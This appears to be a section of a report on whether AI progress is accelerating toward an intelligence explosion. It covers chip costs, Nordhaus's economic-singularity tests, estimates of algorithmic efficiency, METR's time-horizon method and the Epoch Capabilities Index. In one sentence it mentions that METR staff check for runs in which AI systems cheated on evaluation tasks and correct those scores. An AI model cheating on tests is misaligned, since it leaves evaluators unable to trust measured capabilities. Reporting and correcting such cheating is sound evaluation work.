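The amount of computing a dollar buys also varies widely. An H100 sells for about $25,000. SemiAnalysis estimates that Amazon's own chip, Trainium2, costs Amazon about $4,000. It has about two-thirds of the H100's speed, so Amazon pays roughly a quarter as much for the same peak computing power. A company that switched from Nvidia's chips to its own could therefore spend less and still get more computing. Shortages have the opposite effect, making computing more expensive. Epoch AI expects a compute crunch, especially for long agent tasks, that would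 raise the price of using frontier models.

Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers, and these developers use part of their share to serve customers rather than do research. Their compute bills are a somewhat closer measure of research input than total AI compute is. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its compute spending is growing 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold for OpenAI. The split between research and serving customers matters more than either total.

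### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

AI infrastructure accounted for 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share, so the boom is now visible in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed checking such statistics for signs of a singularity, which he defined as a point after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. He argued that the key question is how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labor.

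In one of his simulations, described in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the number of workers is constant and technology makes capital 10% more productive each year. The elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital is 1.25. (This elasticity describes the whole economy, not AI research.) Because it is above 1, capital takes over more and more of the work as it gets better, and its share of income rises. Growth then accelerates even though innovation never does, because:

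growth of output = capital's share × (growth of the capital stock + growth of its productivity)

Suppose the capital stock grows as fast as output. With 10% productivity growth, the economy grows 5% a year when capital's share is one third, 10% when it is half and 40% when it is four fifths.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from this kind of model, and the data contradicted four. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* describes several of the results. US productivity growth was not accelerating. The prices of investment goods were not falling ever faster relative to wages, and the capital stock was not rising rapidly relative to output. The two favorable signs were that capital's share of income was rising, though slowly, and that information technology made up a growing part of all capital. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the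 singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, interprets this as not before 2100.

He published the paper in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021, before the current investment boom, so the results are out of date. The tests are still useful for judging whether AI is transforming the economy, and new data could change their results. They are much less useful for detecting an intelligence explosion early, because national productivity, like world output, may change only late in the process. Capital's share of income can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker competition.

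### What a hardware slowdown could settle

Growth in hardware is the main rival explanation for faster AI progress. Worldwide chip sales have not accelerated since 2024, so they can't by themselves explain an acceleration in capabilities over the same period. But the hardware available for frontier AI has grown faster than the sales figures suggest, because the leading developers' compute has grown faster than the industry's and newer chips are much better at running agents.

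Growth in chip sales has already slowed once, after 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster after reasoning models appeared in late 2024. One would expect this if software can speed up progress without faster hardware growth, but it is weak evidence because the total stock of chips was still growing quickly and a single change in method may explain the faster rise.

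The developers' own growth in compute use may soon slow. If they use a third of the world's AI compute, and their use grows 4-fold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it in a little over two years. Epoch AI concludes that the whole industry would have to build faster for the developers' growth to continue, although capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. In June 2026 it projected that the capital spending of five large cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter.

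Even a sharp slowdown in chip sales would take years to show whether software progress depends on hardware growth. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stayed flat, the total stock of chips would still grow about 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.45-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. New chips also take about three months to come into use, and training takes more months. If software progress kept its pace through those years, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't depend on fast hardware growth. If it slowed along with chip growth, a software-driven explosion would look much less likely.

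The cause of the slowdown would matter too. If investors cut spending because AI had stopped improving, slower progress would have caused the chip slowdown. A shortage of factories or electricity would make a cleaner test. Comparing countries might give an earlier hint, since Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and only about 10% to China. But Chinese developers can learn from American models and papers, so their progress doesn't show how fast software would improve if everyone were short of chips.

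## Measuring algorithmic progress

To find out whether software progress depends on hardware growth, researchers must measure software progress separately. Epoch AI collected published estimates of how fast the compute needed for training falls, and their error ranges span about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. This uncertainty greatly affects forecasts. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated AI research with many combinations of plausible inputs. A software-driven intelligence explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

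### Fitting a scaling law to past models

Many estimates start from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its dataset became, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to data.

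Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added time to this formula. They replaced N and D with effective values that grow every year:

effective N = N × e^(n × years)

effective D = D × e^(d × years)

With better algorithms, a newer model performs as if it had more parameters (N) and more training data (D) than it has. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so if better algorithms raise effective N by n log points a year and effective D by d log points a year, they raise effective compute by n + d log points a year.

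They fitted this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. They chose among about 90 versions by checking how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction per year, or 0.99 log points.

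Ho and colleagues applied their trend to the whole period from 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of about 22,000-fold, a figure that other researchers often quote. It is very sensitive to the doubling time. Over nine years, doubling every 8.4 months gives about 7,400-fold, while doubling every 7 months gives 44,000-fold. They did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, and they attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to scale.

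They also tested whether progress had sped up. Splitting the data at the start of 2017 gave a much faster rate afterwards, but splits at other years made little difference. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but had too little data to rule out a smaller one.

Older studies of other fields found similarly rapid progress. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covered problems such as chess, Go and factoring large numbers, found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the compute required for image recognition halved every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. OpenAI found a 44-fold gain in the same field between 2012 and 2019, or 0.54 log points per year. All these studies predate reasoning models, so they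 provide little evidence about the current rate.

The regression method also has a basic difficulty separating the effects of algorithms and compute, because researchers who trained models later usually had more compute and better algorithms. The formula falsely assumes that every company has equally good software at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction. In Epoch AI's newsletter, a co-author of the 2024 regression concedes that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

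### A faster estimate from benchmark scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found faster progress. They measured performance on the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed a simple relation between capability and compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but have the same algorithms and data. The estimate comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of software progress therefore cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. That is 1.8 log points per year, or a doubling of efficiency every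 4.7 months.

The result depends heavily on k. The values of k from the first two Llama generations give 5-fold and 4-fold progress a year, but the value from Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Their full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Their central estimate was 9-fold when they tracked the models with the best software at each date (the highest b) instead of the most capable ones.

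If the relation holds, better software would raise frontier capability by about 0.3 points a year on this scale with training compute fixed. The frontier rose by 0.55 points a year, so more than half of the growth would continue without extra compute. But this assumes that an algorithm saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

The 2.7-fold estimate in the 2024 paper and the 6-fold estimate in the 2025 paper are based on different measures, so the increase doesn't mean that progress accelerated. The 2024 paper measured how well models predict ordinary text and covered only pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The 2025 paper used benchmarks, so its estimate also includes some gains from later training and from data chosen to improve benchmark scores.

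Others have picked a capability level and tracked the least compute any model needed to reach it. This requires fewer assumptions about formulas, but only a handful of models fall near any one level, so a single pair can skew the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

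Epoch AI's list includes an estimate of this kind by Aaron Scher, whose overall guess is 20-fold a year. It also includes a regression by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker that gives 3-fold a year. The newsletter's own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The newsletter also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which was trained with the same amount of compute but scored much lower on a test of general knowledge. That comparison implies 2-fold to 5-fold progress a year.

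### What falling prices measure

Training compute is often secret, but anyone can look up the price of using a model. Falling prices reflect more efficient inference, which would let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips. They also reflect cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

In 2025 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI measured how fast the price per token fell for models that reached a given score on one of six benchmarks. The decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest declines were all recent, and Epoch AI doubted that they would last.

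Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the cost of answering a question rather than the price of a token. Across five benchmarks, the cost of achieving a given score fell 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, expresses the same rate as a fall of 47% a quarter since 2023. The cost fell faster for mathematics (16-fold to 19-fold a year) than for games and puzzles (7-fold to 10-fold).

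The cost of achieving a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, by 75-fold a year. Two years later, it was falling 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early decline came from shrinking premiums rather than greater efficiency.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the effect of algorithms. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying its token price by the number of tokens it used, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models with the best combinations of price and score, the cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep profit margins low. They divided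 the price decline for these models by the decline in hardware prices and attributed the remainder, about 3-fold a year (1.1 log points), to better algorithms and data.

Other price series fall more slowly. Du (2026) found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, with no clear trend for flagship models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that prices in 2025 and 2026 fell by 0.10 log points per year when he followed the same models over time, as statistical agencies do for software, and by 0.73 when he adjusted for the quality of new models. He also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, offsetting the lower price per token.

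The table puts the estimates on one scale. The ranges for training compute are 95% intervals, except those from Scher and the newsletter, which are 80% intervals. The ranges for prices show the spread between benchmarks.

| Source | What fell | Factor per year | Log points per year | Range in log points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012–2019 | Training compute, images | 1.7 | 0.54 | |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute, images | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.33–2.1 |
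| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training compute, text prediction | 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.58–1.8 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Training compute | 3 | 1.1 | 0.7–3.7 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | Training compute, many benchmarks | 6 | 1.8 | 0–3.9 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), best software | Training compute, many benchmarks | 9 | 2.2 | 1.1–3.7 |
| Epoch AI newsletter | Training compute, best guess | 10 | 2.3 | 0.7–3.9 |
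| Scher | Training compute, best guess | 20 | 3.0 | 0.7–5.3 |
| Epoch AI (Cottier) | Price per token at a fixed score | 9–900 | | 2.2–6.8 |
| Roodman and Bye | Cost per question at a fixed score | 13 | 2.6 | 1.9–2.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark at a fixed score | 5–10 | | 1.6–2.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open models | The same, net of hardware | 3 | 1.1 | |
| Du, economy models | Price per token | 1.9 | 0.63 | |
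| Du, mid-range models | Price per token | 1.6 | 0.45 | |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | Price | 2.1 | 0.73 | |
| Zhu, same models | Price | 1.1 | 0.10 | |
| Zhu, per completed task | Price | 1 | 0 | |

### Why the estimates differ

Training and inference efficiency can move in opposite directions. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, which takes more training compute but matches the performance of a larger model that takes more compute to run. An intelligence explosion could draw on both kinds of efficiency, because better training makes AI systems more capable at research and more efficient inference lets more of them run on the same hardware.

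Estimates for a fixed level of performance also differ from those for the frontier. On PhD-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost for the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. The cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because frontier models got bigger and reasoned for longer. A company could therefore count on running 13 times as many automated researchers each year only if last year's model were good enough for AI research.

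The estimates also differ partly because they treat hardware and competition differently. Roodman and Bye's 13-fold decline includes the effects of cheaper computing and any cut in profit margins, while *The Price of Progress* tries to remove both. Prices can also fall because investors cover a company's losses. Open-weight models are a better guide to technical progress, although they lag the best closed models by some months.

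A reasoning model may cost less per token than an older model but use many more tokens per question. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimate is lower than Cottier's. Their data also started later and included almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Finally, companies tune their models to the benchmarks, sometimes by accident when test questions end up in the training data. When Zhu removed the benchmarks that showed signs of this, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the rate of price decline shifted by 0.49 log points per year, two-thirds of his central estimate. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly and still give a badly wrong rate of progress.

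The estimates measure such different things that comparing them by date can't show whether progress is accelerating. For training, a reasonable reading of the central estimates is about 1 to 2.3 log points per year, with a real chance that the true rate is outside that range. Frontier training compute has grown by about 1.6 log points per year, so software and compute have contributed comparable amounts. But adding the two rates assumes that software would have improved just as fast without the extra compute.

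### Removing innovations one at a time

Experiments can test that assumption. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and removed innovations from them one by one, changing the normalization method, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) and several other components. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

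Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer, would give a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer arrived in 2017. The measured improvement was only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers (which divide text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

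Gundlach and colleagues then looked for the missing gains by training models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold for an easy loss target to 29-fold for a harder one that required more compute. The newer refinements of the transformer saved about the same fraction of compute at every size tested.

The reason is that the two designs have different scaling exponents. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−p) for an LSTM and C^(−q) for a transformer, where C is compute and q is larger than p. Working out how much compute each design needs for the same loss gives:

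transformer's compute saving ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

Here C is the compute the LSTM would need. If the exponents were equal, the saving would be constant. In the projections by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's saving grows about 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold, so the saving rises roughly with the cube root of compute. A thousand times more compute makes the saving about ten times as large.

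Changing how developers divided compute between model size and data also mattered more at larger scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two approaches give similar results for the small models in OpenAI's original experiments, but the older one becomes more wasteful as models grow.

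At the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

Because the gains multiply, they have to be compared on a log scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated to the 2025 frontier and put their share at 91%. The share rises with compute because the scale-dependent gains keep growing while the others stay the same.

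The total gain of 3,360-fold over eleven years averages 0.74 log points per year, somewhat below the estimate from the 2024 regression. A smaller developer would have seen much slower progress. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the estimated gain over a decade is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain from Moore's law.

The choice of reference algorithm can greatly change the measured rate of progress. A company could adopt a mixture-of-experts transformer, invent nothing more, and keep increasing its compute. Its efficiency would improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. But the rate would be zero relative to an ordinary transformer, because mixture-of-experts gives the same 2-fold saving at every scale. Both rates are correct, so a fast rate relative to an old algorithm is not evidence that researchers are still finding better ones.

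This is the best experimental evidence that compute growth has inflated measured algorithmic progress, but the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, which could exaggerate the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by 25%, scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they did not study innovations after 2023 or run experiments on data or reinforcement learning.

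In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) reached a similar conclusion. He and his colleagues combined a literature review with tests on a model of about 165 million parameters. Three changes that help at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain, while published estimates of the gains from the transformer and related advances range from 10-fold to 50-fold at large scale. He attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to compute-dependent advances, though this estimate rests more on his classification of past work than on his small experiments.

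Public speed records seem to show much faster progress at small scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest Keller Jordan started in 2024, volunteers race to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. They cut the time from 45 minutes to under three minutes within about a year. Anyone with the same chips can rerun a winning entry, which makes these records unusually easy to check.

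The contest's records are a poor guide to general efficiency, however. The contest is scored on time, so contestants gain from faster code and lower-precision arithmetic as well as from algorithms that need fewer operations. They also tune everything to one dataset, one target and one type of machine. The records do show that many people working on a plain older recipe can improve it a lot, even with a very small model.

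### The contribution of better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software had improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but their designs aren't different enough to make that plausible. Better training data may explain part of the gap. Regressions such as the 2024 one can't separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, because both reduce the amount of data and compute a model needs.

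Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the strongest case for data as the source of this progress. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba trained its newer Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at benchmark skills. Llama 2 can probably recall more from obscure 2008 forum posts, but benchmarks don't test for that. In this view, part of measured progress comes from training models on the skills that benchmarks test. That part is real progress only if the same skills are useful in research.

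Millidge also points to spending on companies that produce and label data. One of them, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion, according to the same Epoch AI newsletter. The spending shows that AI companies value better data, but it doesn't show how much compute better data saves them.

Another source of efficiency is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce and run an existing capability, but it doesn't by itself give the developer of the best model a better one.

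Direct comparisons of datasets suggest smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, though the team that ran it claimed a 10-fold gain for its own new dataset. These tests used 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Careful filtering may matter less for the largest models, which can absorb more mediocre text and would run out of data if developers kept only the best.

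The Epoch AI newsletter concludes that both data and scale-dependence are important, but leaves open whether they fully explain the measured rates. Some estimates exclude distilled models and synthetic data as far as possible and still show very fast progress.

### Would progress slow without more compute?

If most efficiency gains came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale, the gains should shrink when compute stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on energy, chips or regulation could substantially slow algorithmic progress. This dependence on scale would make a software-driven explosion less likely. It would also mean that estimates of r, the returns to research effort, count gains from larger training runs as results of research.

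A shortage of compute could also stop researchers from finding the next big invention. Google researchers introduced multi-query attention, a technique that reduces memory use, in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models. Its value became clear only as models grew. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

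Tom Davidson of Forethought disputes that frontier-scale tests are essential. He argues that researchers can run smaller experiments and extrapolate, and points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though rising costs mean fewer experiments near frontier scale. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than researchers had a few years ago. This answers part of Davidson's objection but also supports his case, because companies would keep that capacity and could still run such experiments if compute stopped growing.

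A new invention could also bring a large gain even if compute stayed fixed. At 2017 compute levels, the transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM, according to Gundlach and colleagues. A comparable discovery today would bring its full benefit at today's much larger scale as soon as companies adopted it. Without more compute, that benefit would stop growing, and further progress would depend on how often AI researchers could make such discoveries. There have been too few so far for the historical record to settle this.

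A company with a fixed stock of chips could also still make its training runs bigger. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so OpenAI could in principle have made its largest run about ten times bigger by using all of its R&D compute for it. By the cube-root rule, that would roughly double the gain from an invention like the transformer. A company could do this only once, and it would have to give up the experiments that might lead to new ideas.

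DeepSeek-V3 is often cited as an example of progress with limited hardware. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used more powerful chips. The result shows that better software can make up for a large difference in compute. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important techniques work best at scale, so the result doesn't show that a company could have developed them with small models alone.

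Better data may be the most promising way around a compute limit. The Epoch AI newsletter observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. AI researchers might keep improving models by building better reinforcement learning tasks, though nobody has measured how far this could go or whether its benefits also depend on scale. After studying the evidence, the newsletter's author thought an explosion was less likely, but did not think the compute limits were strong enough to rule it out.

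Waiting for compute growth to slow could take years to settle the question. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecast that compute growth would slow by around 2029 and that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years later. Larger experiments could provide an answer sooner. Repeating the comparison of LSTMs and transformers with a thousand times as much compute would require about 10²⁰ FLOP per run, less than a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 2 70B.

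## Tracking what AI systems can do over time

Chips, spending and algorithmic efficiency are inputs to AI progress, while a fast takeoff is a claim about how quickly AI systems' capabilities grow. The debate relies mostly on two measures of capability: METR's time horizon, which covers software work, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which pools many benchmarks.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

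METR rates an AI system by how long the tasks it can do would take a person. The test suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours, and a program scores each answer.

To time the tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), it typically collects four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR has too few valid times and uses an expert's estimate instead. The people it hires have never seen the project before, so someone who knew the code would finish a "two-hour" task in less than two hours.

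METR then gives an AI system tools and runs it six times on each task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, staff look for runs in which the system cheated or ran out of tokens, and correct the scores. Finally they fit a logistic curve for each system:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A more capable system has a higher α, and β is how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When p is 50% the left side is zero, which gives:

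50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

For an 80% horizon, the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, so the task length is shorter. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.36. If the same curve held at higher reliabilities, the system would reach 99% only on tasks of about eight seconds, which is far short of doing 14-hour tasks dependably. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, since measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

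AI systems usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so a time horizon is not the time a system spends working. A system also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task near its horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How the window changes the trend

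The fit doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force exponential growth. Horizons have grown exponentially anyway, but the rate depends on which years one includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) replaced an older suite of 170 tasks and gave doubling times for three time periods. The last column of the table extends each trend to the end of 2026, starting from the 320 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

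| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite | Log points per year | Horizon projected for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 1.3 | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.9 | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 2.9 | 124 hours |

From the same starting point, forecasts based on the longest and shortest windows differ by a factor of more than five after 13 months. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose between such trends. She predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, close to the long-run trend (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By late February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours.

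METR's latest fit uses a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks, introduced in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to press coverage summarized in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days, or 2.3 log points per year). A work week is close to the 45 hours projected from the data since 2023 and far below the 124 hours projected from the data since 2024, but the comparison is rough because the suite changed.

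Changing the tasks can change the measured trend even when the models stay the same. When METR moved to the 228-task suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, while its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed this easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached about 40, so part of the apparent speed-up may come from the tasks rather than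 from faster progress in AI. The tasks can't account for all of it, because METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, nine months later) are both past the easy stretch and imply a doubling every 113 days.

Errors in the human times affect the trend much less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times instead of exact ones. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all horizons equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The analysis could not rule out that METR hired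 stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, their times would understate how long those tasks are, and by more at the top of the range, which would change the slope.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Time horizons depend on one organization's software tasks. The ECI uses far more evidence, 37 benchmarks by Todd's count, but benchmark scores are hard to combine. A score of 80% on an easy test may reflect less ability than 20% on a hard one, and few models have been run on every test.

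Epoch AI handles this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = σ(a × (θ − b))

θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty the expected score is 50%, and when a × (θ − b) is 2 it is 88%. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Models that took both an old test and a new one tie the two together, so a 2022 model and a 2026 model can share a scale even if they have no test in common.

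The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more ability than 130. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the ECI can combine many benchmarks because its scores, unlike time horizons, are not tied to human work, which also makes them harder to interpret.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Software skill probably matters more than mathematics for a feedback loop in AI research.

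### Finding a break in the trend

Epoch AI fitted two lines with a break between them and found that the best ECI score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40%, starting in October 2024.

The size of the break in the ECI's trend depends on which early model the trend starts from. Google's GLaM had the best score in December 2021, at 109, and from there to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 the record rose 7.9 points a year. GPT-3.5 came out only three months after GLaM but scored almost ten points higher, and starting from it lowers the rate to 4.2 points a year. From GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the record rose 16.6 points a year, about twice the first rate and four times the second.

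A line with a break will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has more adjustable parameters. It is fairer to compare how well they predict data not used in the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves this way, including a straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and several curves that keep bending upward, one of which reaches infinity at a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It then checked whether leaving out any single model would change the ranking of the curves.

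On three of four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, rather than a single straight line. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. No acceleration appeared on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not trained for. But its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change in trend would be hard to see.

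This is good evidence that progress sped up in mathematics and programming, but weaker evidence about the shape of the acceleration. Several curves that steepen continuously predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The data up to early 2026 are therefore compatible with either a one-time change of pace or a self-sustaining acceleration. When the speedup began is also uncertain. The ECI's break in April 2024 came five months before o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

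### Measuring jumps in years of progress

Some researchers expect AI to improve in a sudden jump rather than along a steeper line. To find out how often technologies do this, AI Impacts studied more than thirty historical trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by asking how long the earlier trend would have taken to get as far:

size of jump in years = (new record − value the old trend predicts) ÷ old growth per year

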